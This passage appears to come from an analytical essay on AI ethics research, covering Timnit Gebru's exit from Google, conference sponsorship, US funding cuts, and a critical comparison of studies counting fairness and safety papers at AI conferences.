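- Companies can profit from models that manipulate language without understanding it, which draws researchers away from other approaches.
- The output is so fluent that people can use it to deceive others.

Google and Gebru gave different accounts of what happened next. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru wrote that she would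 leave unless Google told her who the reviewers were and exactly what they had said, and Google accepted her resignation.

Gebru told colleagues that she had informed the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. Managers then called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper. At first they refused to show her the criticisms, and later they offered only to have her manager read them to her from a confidential document. She said she had wanted to agree a leaving date after her holiday, but Google dismissed her at once. According to Fortune (2020), she said her managers gave the reason as a message in which she had accused the company of supporting diversity only in words.

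By both accounts, Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, and Google ended her employment sooner than she wanted. Dean's criticism of the paper is open to doubt. The draft had 128 references and did mention some work on efficiency and bias. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

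Google's order to retract the paper matters more here than whether Gebru resigned, and both sides confirm the order in substance. Google tried to stop its own ethics researchers from publishing criticism of a technology it depended on, but FAccT published the paper in March 2021. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on other researchers, which is hard to measure because papers that people decide not to write leave no record.

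Google also dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. According to Fortune (2021), the company said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure, and Google promised to grade executives on diversity goals, according to NDTV.

### Looking for cleaner money

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship about a week after Mitchell's dismissal. Its organisers told VentureBeat that keeping the sponsorship would not be in the community's interests. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, remained a sponsor. In 2022 the steering committee rejected sponsorship from Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspected that members were voting against whichever companies had been in the news, even if other sponsors were similar. A quarter of the 72 committee members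 had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Barocas worked for Microsoft, which gave $5,000 that year.

Their review takes the dangers of sponsorship seriously. Sponsors might influence which questions researchers ask, gain a reputation they don't deserve, get an advantage in recruiting, or make demands that a dependent conference cannot refuse. But the review also compares sponsorship to a tax on the companies that cause many of the problems. Foundations are not a clean alternative, because many get their money from technology fortunes and invest in the same companies. A conference that turns to foundations may also divert money from campaign groups that have no other source of funding.

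Gebru tried to work outside the companies. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It started with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, according to Tech Brew (2021), and the Rockefeller Foundation added nearly $200,000 (*Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*, 2022). For comparison, Facebook alone had given $7.5 million to a new AI ethics centre in Munich. Gebru wrote that the leaders who push out people like her also control large philanthropies, and that her colleagues could therefore lose their jobs if a funder took offence. DAIR planned to earn more of its income from consulting.

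The FAccT community was still divided over how much company funding was acceptable in the summer of 2025, when Dudy, Simson and Long asked people to vote on statements about the conference for *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026). Only 3% agreed that FAccT should stop giving attendees financial support so that it could rely less on sponsors, while 72% disagreed. This shows that people value travel grants more than it shows that they welcome company money. The 128 voters were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5% of the members of the conference's main online channel.

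At the 2026 meeting, danah boyd and three colleagues presented a paper on AI as a political and economic project as well as a technology. In *New Paper Alert*, boyd (2026) says that those who fund and build AI work through networks of wealth and power and try to sustain those networks. Papers like this are a reason to doubt that sponsors control the programme.

### Cuts at companies and in Washington

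Companies began to cut their ethics staff well before the US government changed its policy. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. In early 2023, Microsoft closed a team that advised its product designers on ethics, though it kept its Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI. Closing an advisory team may harm products more than the research literature, since such teams publish fewer papers than a group like FATE.

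Since January 2025 the Trump administration has changed both grants and official language:

- In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US standards agency, NIST, had removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it sought in partners of its AI Safety Institute. It asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead.
- In April an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal idea behind the 0.8 standard. It also told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose liability for disparate impact.
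- From April the NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, giving diversity programmes and research on misinformation as examples. A federal judge later ordered it to restore some of those held by University of California researchers.
- In July the government's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It did not ask NIST to delete "fairness" or "bias".

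More of the cancelled NSF grants were in science education than in any other area, so the total is weak evidence of cuts to research on algorithmic fairness. NSF's programme with Amazon, now listed as archived, ended as planned after three years, with the 2022 awards, and was not cancelled. But those awards lasted up to three years, so many of the researchers would have needed new funding just as the government's priorities changed.

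Other funders have replaced some of the money. In October 2025 ten American foundations committed $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI, though it also covers education, work and culture. Britain's public research funder had put £31 million into a responsible AI programme in 2023.

It is too early to say how much the American cuts have reduced research on fairness. Submissions to FAccT rose in 2026, but many authors work outside the United States, and papers often appear a year or more after the grant that paid for them. Researchers may also have changed their vocabulary. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that NSF staff were searching existing grants for words such as "bias" and "equity". An American who studies unequal error rates now has a reason to call the subject "reliability", and a count of papers that mention "fairness" would miss that work.

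## How can attention to a research topic be counted, and what did the first counts find?

Counting papers about fairness requires first deciding which papers qualify. A large conference has thousands of papers, too many for most teams to read. Bibliometrics, the study of a research field by counting and linking its publications, authors and citations, offers several shortcuts. Each shortcut has typical errors, and the early counts of AI ethics papers contain most of them.

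### Precision and recall

Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, 50 of which are about fairness. A researcher searches the titles for words beginning with "fair" and gets 40 matches. Thirty are about fairness, and the other ten have titles such as "A Fair Comparison of Two Sorting Algorithms".

Precision is the share of matches that are relevant, here 30 out of 40 (75%). Recall is the share of relevant papers that the search finds, here 30 out of 50 (60%). Anyone who knows both can correct the count:

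40 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 50

Precision is easy to estimate, because the researcher can read the 40 matches. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the 20 missed papers are scattered among 960 unmatched ones, and someone who read 100 of those would expect to find only about two. Researchers therefore often check precision but not recall.

A constant search error has little effect on a trend, but an error that changes over time can produce a false one. If authors start to use the word "fairness" for work they used to call something else, the search's recall might rise from 60% to 90%. It would then find 50% more relevant papers even though the amount of research had not grown.

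### Ways of sorting papers

Titles are public and short, and authors choose the words with care. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, searched only titles and keywords because the abstracts of computer science papers often mention background and practical uses that have little to do with the research. This narrower search misses more relevant papers. For example, "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", which introduced equalised odds, has neither "fair" nor "bias" in its title.

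A search of abstracts would find more such papers, but also many that mention fairness only in passing. Searching full texts makes this problem worse. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) excluded papers that used the keywords only in their references or acknowledgements.

Some words also have two meanings. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of research ethics in computer security, counts phrases such as "review board" and "IRB approval", which refer to permission for research on people. These phrases suit that study, but using them to count AI ethics papers would include any paper that reports getting permission for a survey.

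Hand coding, in which people read each paper and label it, avoids most of these mistakes but takes a long time. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) collected 1,674 search results and analysed 179 documents, using 378 codes. Readers also disagree about borderline cases, and this may not show in the usual figures. Suppose two people each label five papers out of 100 as being about fairness, but only two papers are on both lists. They agree on 94 of the 100 papers, but on only two of the eight that either of them picked. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, would be a poor 0.37.

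Topic models are programs that group words that tend to occur in the same papers. A researcher then reads and names each group. Nobody has to choose search terms in advance, but the number of groups depends on the program's settings, and the names depend on the researcher. The words can still mislead. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used a related method to arrange terms in a tree in *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence* (2021). They warned that "fairness" can also be a technical constraint in reinforcement learning, and that fraud detection is a routine task for machine learning.

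A language model can compare thousands of abstracts with a written definition of a topic. It would probably classify a paper on equal opportunity as fairness research whatever its title. But a small change in the definition can reclassify many borderline papers at once, and the model may make the same mistake thousands of times. Researchers need to check a sample against human labels and use the same model for every year, since switching models could be mistaken for a change in the field.

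Network methods count links. A co-authorship network joins people who have written together, and a co-citation network joins two works whenever a third cites both. These networks show who works with whom and which literature they share, but not what the papers argue. For example, two works may be cited together because one refutes the other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) acknowledges this limit and also analyses the content of the most cited works.

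### Which papers, and out of how many

Even a perfect method of counting can give very different results depending on which papers are included. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers to its main track and FAccT had 206. If 3% of the NeurIPS papers dealt with fairness, accountability or justice, that would be about 159 papers. Adding FAccT, a conference devoted to these subjects, and treating all its papers as relevant would raise the total to 365 and the share to 6.6%. The higher share would no longer describe mainstream AI research alone.

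The number of papers in the denominator matters just as much. If a conference grows from 1,000 papers to 5,000 while its fairness papers increase from 20 to 50, one can accurately report either a 150% rise in their number or a fall in their share from 2% to 1%.

Counting the same paper twice inflates the total. For their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues found 12,952 articles in Scopus and 10,043 in the Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications. Removing duplicates left 18,298, so adding the two figures would have overstated the total by 4,697. Categories can cause a similar problem. A paper on both privacy and fairness may count once under each, so adding the two categories would count it twice.

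### Ethics words in 110,108 titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, made an early large count of ethics-related papers in mainstream AI. They collected 59,352 papers from six AI and robotics conferences and 50,756 from computing journals, covering 1981 to 2017, and searched the titles for 28 words. They dropped "control" and "social" from an earlier list because these mostly matched papers on control systems and social networks. They also checked the matches and removed those unrelated to ethics.

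They then divided the number of matches by the number of papers. At the main AI and robotics conferences, this ratio never exceeded about 0.012 in any five-year period, or one match in 83 titles. In the computing journals it reached 0.08. In 2017 the six conferences had 24 matches in total, including three at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and three at ICML. Prates and his colleagues concluded that the field was paying little attention to ethics.

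The word list is the main weakness. It includes "privacy", "secure" and "security", which usually indicate technical work on protecting data, and "fooling", which researchers use for tricking a classifier with altered images. It has "accountability" and "machine bias", but not "fairness", "justice", "discrimination" or plain "bias". Here is how it would treat some titles from the history of the field, most of which appeared outside the venues in the study:

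| Title | Matches |
|---|---|
| Accountability in a Computerized Society | 2 ("accountability", "society") |
| Bias in Computer Systems | 0 |
| Discrimination-aware data mining | 0 |
| Fairness Through Awareness | 0 |
| Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning | 0 |

The last of these appeared at one of the six conferences, NIPS, in 2016. Prates and his colleagues compared ethics with two lists of technical terms, one of which includes "learning", so their method would count this paper as technical work and not as ethics. The comparison is also lopsided, because almost any single subject will look rare compared with "learning" at a machine-learning conference.

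Better search terms would probably not have changed the finding that few titles concerned ethics, at least up to 2017. NIPS had three matches in 2016, a rate of 0.005, which implies roughly 600 papers. Even if the search had missed ten papers on fairness, the rate would have been only about 2%. But the study is of little use for judging how fast fairness research was growing, because its search could detect little of that research. It also left out workshops, including the one in Montreal in 2014.

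Prates and his colleagues checked whether titles were a fair guide to abstracts. Where they had both, they calculated how often a word in a paper's abstract also appeared in its title. The figure was 11.53% for the ethics words and 8.71% for the technical ones, so 100 title matches would correspond to about 870 abstract matches for ethics words and about 1,150 for technical ones. A title search misses most uses of both, but it misses a slightly smaller share of the ethics words, so technical words should outnumber ethics words by even more in abstracts.

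This is a sensible check on one possible bias, but it cannot reveal papers that use words missing from the list. Its result also seems to conflict with the paper's finding that searching the abstracts from AAAI and NIPS made almost no difference to the frequency of ethics words. If only about one in nine of the ethics words in abstracts also appears in the title, abstracts should contain many more matches than titles.

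Some of the yearly figures should also be read with caution. ICML's highest rate, 0.023 in 1994, comes from a single paper. For a group of eight IEEE journals on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems, the yearly rate never fell below 0.12 between 1990 and 2004, well above the stated maximum of 0.08 for journals. In 1992 it was 0.32. It is hard to believe that nearly a third of the titles in these journals referred to ethics that year, and the paper does not explain the figure.

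### The same count in the AI Index

The AI Index (2021) published an update of the count, which the same three researchers had extended to 2019. The number of titles with ethics words had grown significantly since 2015, but the conferences had grown too, and the average number of matches per title remained low.

The update kept the same 28 words, so it still did not count "fairness", even though the specialist conference on the subject had begun in 2018. The report also describes its results loosely. According to its text, "submissions" on ethics more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, but its charts stop at 2019, and the original study used published papers. The appendix describes counting papers with at least one match, whereas the 2018 study counted every match, so a title containing both "privacy" and "security" would add one under the appendix's method and two under the 2018 study's.

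The editors wrote that they were "surprised to discover how little data there is" on ethics in AI. The lack of data may explain why they used a list that left out "fairness", even though the word is in the name of the field's own conference.

### Searching whole databases

Other researchers searched entire databases, which include the law reviews and philosophy journals that a count of conferences misses. Borenstein and colleagues searched for titles in Google Scholar, and Zhang and colleagues used the Web of Science for their 2021 study. In *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Chuang and colleagues (2022) used Microsoft Academic Graph, which has since closed. In the bibliometric study *AI Ethics*, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched Scopus twice.

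| Study | What had to match | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and colleagues | "Ethics" or "ethical", and "AI" or "artificial intelligence", in the title | 1985 to part of 2020 | 951 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | "Artificial intelligence" or "big data", and one of 14 terms such as "ethic\*", "crimin\*" or "fairness\*" | To October 2020 | 4,375 |
| Chuang and colleagues | The subjects "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" | 1952 to July 2021 | 1,585 |
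| Gao and colleagues, first search | One of ten phrases, such as "AI ethics" or "machine ethics" | 2004 to July 2023 | 2,457 |
| Gao and colleagues, second search | "AI ethics", or "ethics" or "ethical" together with "artificial intelligence" | The past 20 years | 759 |

(An asterisk stands for any ending, so "ethic\*" finds "ethics" and "ethical".)

These totals measure different things. Even within Scopus, Gao and colleagues' first search found more than three times as many articles as their second. *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence's ethical and social dynamics* (2025) is based on only 234 Scopus publications from 2014 to 2024.

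Every search misses some relevant papers. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues counts a paper on fairness in machine learning only if it also mentions artificial intelligence or big data. Gao and colleagues name "roboethics" as one of the fields in which people discussed AI ethics before it had that name, but their search terms include "robot ethics" and "robotic ethics", not "roboethics". *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of the keywords on 83 papers, recommended that later searches include different wordings of the same topic.

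Searches also return papers on other subjects. One of the journals with the most articles in the 2021 study is the *Russian Journal of Criminology*, presumably because of the search term "crimin\*". The problem looks much worse in Chuang and colleagues' data, where the most productive author is the roboticist Oussama Khatib, the leading journal is a robotics magazine, and the most cited paper appeared in *Annals of Surgery* in 2004. The database's program-assigned subject labels are a likely cause.

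Such noise can distort a trend as well as a total. Chuang and colleagues collected 453 papers from 2000 to 2009 and 720 from the following decade, a 59% rise. Borenstein and colleagues' yearly figures add up to 30 titles in the first decade and 572 in the second, 19 times as many. If Chuang and colleagues' collection includes hundreds of ordinary robotics papers, they would hide most of the growth in ethics papers.

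The choice of search terms affects which countries seem to lead. In the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, the United States had 1,011 articles, the United Kingdom 496 and China 266. They had left out "privacy" because it would have brought in many technical cybersecurity papers with no ethical content. In 2024 much the same team studied "responsible AI" and included "privacy", "security" and "reliab\*". China, the United States and India produced more than half of the 17,799 articles, and the United Kingdom was no longer in the top three. Only 380 of the articles used the phrase "responsible AI", and Western universities and companies were prominent in that group.

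Percentages by country can also mislead when the database doesn't record a country for every paper. Chuang and colleagues attribute 286 articles to the United States and report this as 47.59% of all papers. The 286 articles are 18% of the study's 1,585 papers; the reported percentage is based on the roughly 600 papers for which the database recorded a country.

Gao and colleagues say AI ethics was formally established as a discipline in 2014, when the term appeared once in their data. It appeared 148 times in 2022. A single use is weak evidence that a discipline had formed, and the later increase partly reflects a change of label. A philosopher who wrote about "machine ethics" in 2006 might have called the same work "AI ethics" in 2020. Gao and colleagues explain that some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in the 2000s, after years of broken promises, and that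 researchers returned to it after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012.

Still, relabelling is unlikely to explain all the growth in Borenstein and colleagues' count, which rose from 10 titles in 2015 to 334 in 2019. Work on AI ethics also grew faster than AI research overall. Between 2015 and 2020, titles on AI ethics rose 34-fold, even with 2020 incomplete, while the number of AI papers on a leading preprint server rose a little more than sixfold, according to the AI Index. Dividing one number by the other would not give the share of AI research that concerns ethics, however, because the ethics titles come from every discipline and the preprints mostly from technical fields.

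## How much of mainstream AI research is about fairness, and has AI safety overtaken it?

Roughly 1% to 3% of the papers accepted at the large general AI conferences in 2025 were about fairness. Safety papers probably outnumbered them, but by how much depends heavily on what counts as safety. Three current counts are relevant, and all of them include specialist conferences such as FAccT as well as the general ones.

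| Count | Coverage | Sorting method | Fairness or ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2019–25 | Keywords | 462 on fairness and bias in 2025 | 641 on security and safety in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–25 | Language models | 1,213 on ethics in 2025 | 1,282 in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–25 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,959 purely on ethics, all years | 2,874 purely on safety, all years |

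### The AI Index

For its AI Index, Stanford HAI searches the papers accepted at AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS for keywords and sorts the matches into four topics. The 2025 figures below come from the 2026 edition, and the 2019 figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Topic | Papers in 2019 | Papers in 2025 | Growth | Share of topic labels, 2019 | Share of topic labels, 2025 |
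|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 462 | 8.1 times | 16% | 26% |
| Security and safety | 162 | 641 | 4.0 times | 47% | 37% |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 405 | 4.6 times | 26% | 23% |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 248 | 6.4 times | 11% | 14% |

Security and safety was already the largest area in 2019 and has led every year since except 2023, when transparency was ahead. It is not the fastest growing, although Stanford HAI says it "has become the largest and fastest growing area". Privacy papers rose by 33% in 2025, compared with 23% for security and safety, and over the whole period fairness grew about twice as fast as security and safety. Security and safety did add the most papers, 479 compared with 405 for fairness.

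Each share is a fraction of labels, not papers, because one paper can have several labels. In 2025, 1,521 papers had 1,756 labels. The safety category includes security, so a paper on protecting a model from hackers may be in the same category as one on losing control of a model.

The conferences were also growing. Silva and Oduro list how many papers the same six conferences accepted each year from 2020. Dividing the AI Index counts by those totals gives rough shares of all accepted papers.

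| Year | Accepted papers | Fairness and bias | Security and safety | All responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,417 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| 2022 | 6,646 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 8,580 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 11,738 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 15,945 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

By this measure, both topics gained about one percentage point in five years, and both fell slightly in 2025. The number of responsible AI papers rose by 19% that year, but the six conferences grew by 36%.

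These shares include FAccT and AIES, which together had about 270 responsible AI papers in 2025. Fairness papers therefore made up between 1.2% and 3% of what the four general conferences accepted. The low figure, about 190 papers, assumes that all 270 of the FAccT and AIES papers were about fairness, and the high figure assumes that none were.

### Was the share flat?

According to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, "a proportion that has remained flat since 2019". The 2025 edition's figures contradict the claim that the share stayed flat. NeurIPS fell from 13.8% in 2023 to 9.0% in 2024, while ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. AAAI fell from 13.4% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, which the 2026 edition does mention.

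Researchers' interests are unlikely to have moved so fast. Given how many papers each conference accepted, these percentages imply that NeurIPS went from about 440 responsible AI papers to 360 in a year, while ICML went from about 60 to 215, even though many of the same people submit to both. A change in how Stanford HAI gathered or searched the papers might explain the jumps better, though neither edition mentions one beside the figures.

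The country figures look even less reliable. For 2024, the 2025 edition lists 669 responsible AI papers from the United States and 268 from China. The 2026 edition lists 788 and 322 for the same year, although the total number of papers is 1,278 in both editions. It then reports 812 Chinese papers and 394 American ones for 2025, which would mean that American output halved in one year while the total grew. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. Until another count finds the same drop, it is too early to attribute it to the cuts in Washington or to any other cause.

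### What the keywords miss

The AI Index keywords match 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES. Nearly everything at FAccT is about responsible AI in the ordinary sense of the phrase, so the keywords seem to miss about a third of it. If they missed the same proportion at the general conferences, the true share there would be about 12% rather than 8%. But technical authors may use the standard terms more consistently than lawyers do, and false matches inflate the count.

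The paper count's categories capture accountability and justice least well. The 2026 edition lists "accountability and liability" among the dimensions of responsible AI, but the paper count has no such category, and justice appears in neither list. A paper on whether someone refused a loan can sue the bank would count only if it contained a keyword from one of the four topics.

### Sorting 69,290 abstracts with a language model

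Silva and Oduro collected the main-track papers from four general machine-learning conferences, three language-technology conferences and three specialist ones. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: ethics; safety; reliability and explanation; or everything else. Borderline papers were kept as ethics or safety. A second DeepSeek model then checked the 8,374 candidates and removed those in which ethics or safety was only a minor concern, leaving 6,408 papers.

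| Years | Ethics papers | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 318 | 4.6% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–24 | 2,695 | 6.4% | 866 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 1,213 | 6.0% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The share of papers on ethics stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout. The number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580 in 2024, as researchers turned to attacking and restraining chatbots.

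Safety passed ethics in 2025 by 69 papers out of nearly 2,500, a lead too small to trust given how many borderline cases the models classified. At the seven general conferences the lead was much larger, 1,255 papers to 836, and classification errors are unlikely to explain it. Over all six years, ethics had almost twice as many papers as safety.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a sample of papers through a model from a different family, Google's Gemma. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage in 98% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but they agreed much less on whether the concern was more than a side note (kappa of 0.46). One author then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's label in 96 cases. Among the 30 first-stage disagreements, the study's label was right in only 12, and the other 18 were papers that its model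 should have dropped, which the second stage was meant to catch. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the count.

The result also depends on how Silva and Oduro classify interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They count it as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the model is a toy. About a third of the safety papers in 2025 were interpretability papers of this kind. Without them, safety would have had about 865 papers that year, well behind ethics, and the two would have been level at the general conferences.

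A similar objection applies to the ethics total. About 22% of ethics papers are about privacy, rising to almost half at NeurIPS and ICML. Much of this work is mathematics for training models without exposing anybody's data, and the researchers who do it might not call it AI ethics. Excluding both interpretability and privacy would put ethics slightly ahead, with about 950 papers to 865.

Fairness and discrimination make up the largest share of ethics papers, with 1,778 over the six years, or 42%. The share has stayed near 40%, which suggests about 485 fairness papers in 2025, or 2.4% of all papers the ten conferences accepted. The AI Index figures gave a similar result, 2.9%, for a different set of conferences and by a much cruder method, which makes both estimates more believable.

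In this count, 194 papers over six years were about accountability and transparency and another 178 were about auditing, together making up 0.5% of all accepted papers. Only 70 were mainly about contesting a decision or getting it corrected. Justice has no separate category here either. The closest is "participation and power", with 194 papers on subjects such as community-led design and the treatment of data workers.

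### Same papers, different labels

Roytburg and Miller started with a much larger set of 102,329 papers, including workshops and demonstrations. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and tested them on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords found 91% of the relevant safety papers and 80% of the relevant ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", which appear in almost all machine-learning papers. So they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the 11,831 matches and keep only papers whose main contribution was to ethics or safety, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety keywords as "pure safety", those with only ethics keywords as "pure ethics", and the 609 with both as "mixed".

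Roytburg and Miller's two pure groups are almost the same size, whereas Silva and Oduro counted twice as much ethics as safety over the same years. Missing data can't explain the difference. Roytburg and Miller had no NeurIPS or ICML papers from 2025, when safety was strongest, so their safety total should, if anything, be too low.

Silva and Oduro found the reason by matching 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. For each paper, they compared Gemini's category with the class from their own first stage.

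| Category in Roytburg and Miller's data | Papers | Ethics in the newer count | Safety | Reliability | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 10% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18% | 19% | 45% | 18% |

The two teams largely agree about what counts as ethics, but they agree on barely a quarter of the safety papers. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, measuring a model's uncertainty, and proving mathematically that a model will behave as intended. Silva and Oduro put nearly all of that under reliability. They took their narrower definition of safety from the leading AI companies' safety policies, because those policies determine which dangers make a company act.

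Both definitions are valid, but they lead to different histories. On the narrow one, safety hardly existed at these conferences in 2020 and then grew thirteenfold as a share of papers. On a broad one, safety was already a large subject before chatbots. In the AI Index, for example, security and safety had almost three times as many papers as fairness in 2019, so safety did not need to overtake fairness later. After 2023, one kind of safety research, on large language models and how people might misuse or lose control of them, became common very quickly.

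### The papers about something else

All these counts sort papers by their main subject. Nine in ten papers are on other subjects. Their authors might still have thought about who would benefit or suffer, but the counts would capture little of this.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, published at FAccT in 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers line by line, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, and noted what each presented as a merit. They found 59 such values, the most frequent being performance, generalisation to new data, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on earlier work, and novelty. Only 15 of the papers connected their project to a societal need, and one discussed possible harm.

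This describes the field before NeurIPS required broader impact statements in 2020, and the most cited papers are not typical. A paper on a faster way to train any model is likely to be cited often, and it has less reason to discuss loan applicants than a paper about lending. Still, 1% is very low, and it helps to explain why people at specialist conferences felt they were talking only to each other. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on papers from the 2020s, so it is unclear whether the impact statements and checklists changed the merits researchers claim for their work.

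### Do the two fields work together?

Roytburg and Miller also built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same camp.

They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own camp. The three figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each. If researchers formed links regardless of camp, about half the links would be between camps.

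To test whether the division could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with 1,000 random versions of two kinds. One kind kept the links but reassigned the labels at random, and the other kept each author's number of links but randomly changed who they were linked to. Fewer than 1% of the random networks were as divided as the real one.

That rules out chance, but not an effect of how authors are labelled. An author's label comes from the keywords in their papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together get the same label, whatever they think of the other camp. Some of the homophily therefore comes from the labelling method, and reshuffling the authors' labels removes it along with any real preference. A fairer test would reshuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels from them.

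"Pure" safety authors have only pure safety papers, so they cannot have written anything with pure ethics authors. Every link between the camps must therefore involve a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. The 83.1% figure depends on how Roytburg and Miller assigned these people to a camp, which their definition of the measure doesn't specify. And if half of the regular authors have used both vocabularies, the camps are less separate than that figure suggests.

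The distances between authors support the same conclusion. In 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, the two are within five co-authorship steps of each other. With shuffled labels the figure would be 21.5%, so the two groups are further apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, slightly less than the share for safety-ethics pairs, so ethics looks more scattered than closed off.

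Roytburg and Miller also worry that the connection depends on a few people, since 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure is still 52.9% when the camp labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers, as in most sciences.

Ethics and safety papers may be converging in content, even if their authors rarely meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups. (The totals are close because of how the papers were collected, so they can't be used to compare the sizes of the fields.) They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. The two collections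 have grown more alike over the years, chiefly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Another possible explanation is that both fields now study language models and so use the same nouns.

### Is safety a distraction?

The quarrel between the fields became public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The first work it cited was "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out the harm that companies were already doing.

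Roytburg and Miller give the name "distraction argument" to the claim that money, talent and public attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing an unlikely catastrophe is lost to people AI is hurting now, many of them in groups with little power. On this view, those people are in effect told to wait for justice until the larger danger has passed.

People who put extinction risk ahead of fairness usually argue from scale. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* that machines much smarter than people were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The physicist Max Tegmark said that once we are all extinct, the other issues cease to matter. The point is hard to dispute, since extinction would also kill everyone who suffers discrimination. But it justifies giving extinction risk priority only if the danger is likely enough and research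 can reduce it, and many critics doubt one or the other.

Silva and Oduro, who quote both men, object to ranking harms by how much of humanity they threaten, because this puts harm to a minority below harm to everybody even when the harm to the minority is far more certain. They argue that this is how anti-Black racism fell outside the definition of safety. The leading companies' safety policies require action when a model could help with weapons or hacking, or could escape control. Most don't require it for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies do cover discrimination.

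Their count of papers supports part of this. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their own rules normally classify work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that three described the harm as a safety problem. Even researchers who found that toxic-language filters or alignment training worked badly for speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because a safety measure that harms some of the people it is meant to protect would seem to be a safety problem by any definition.

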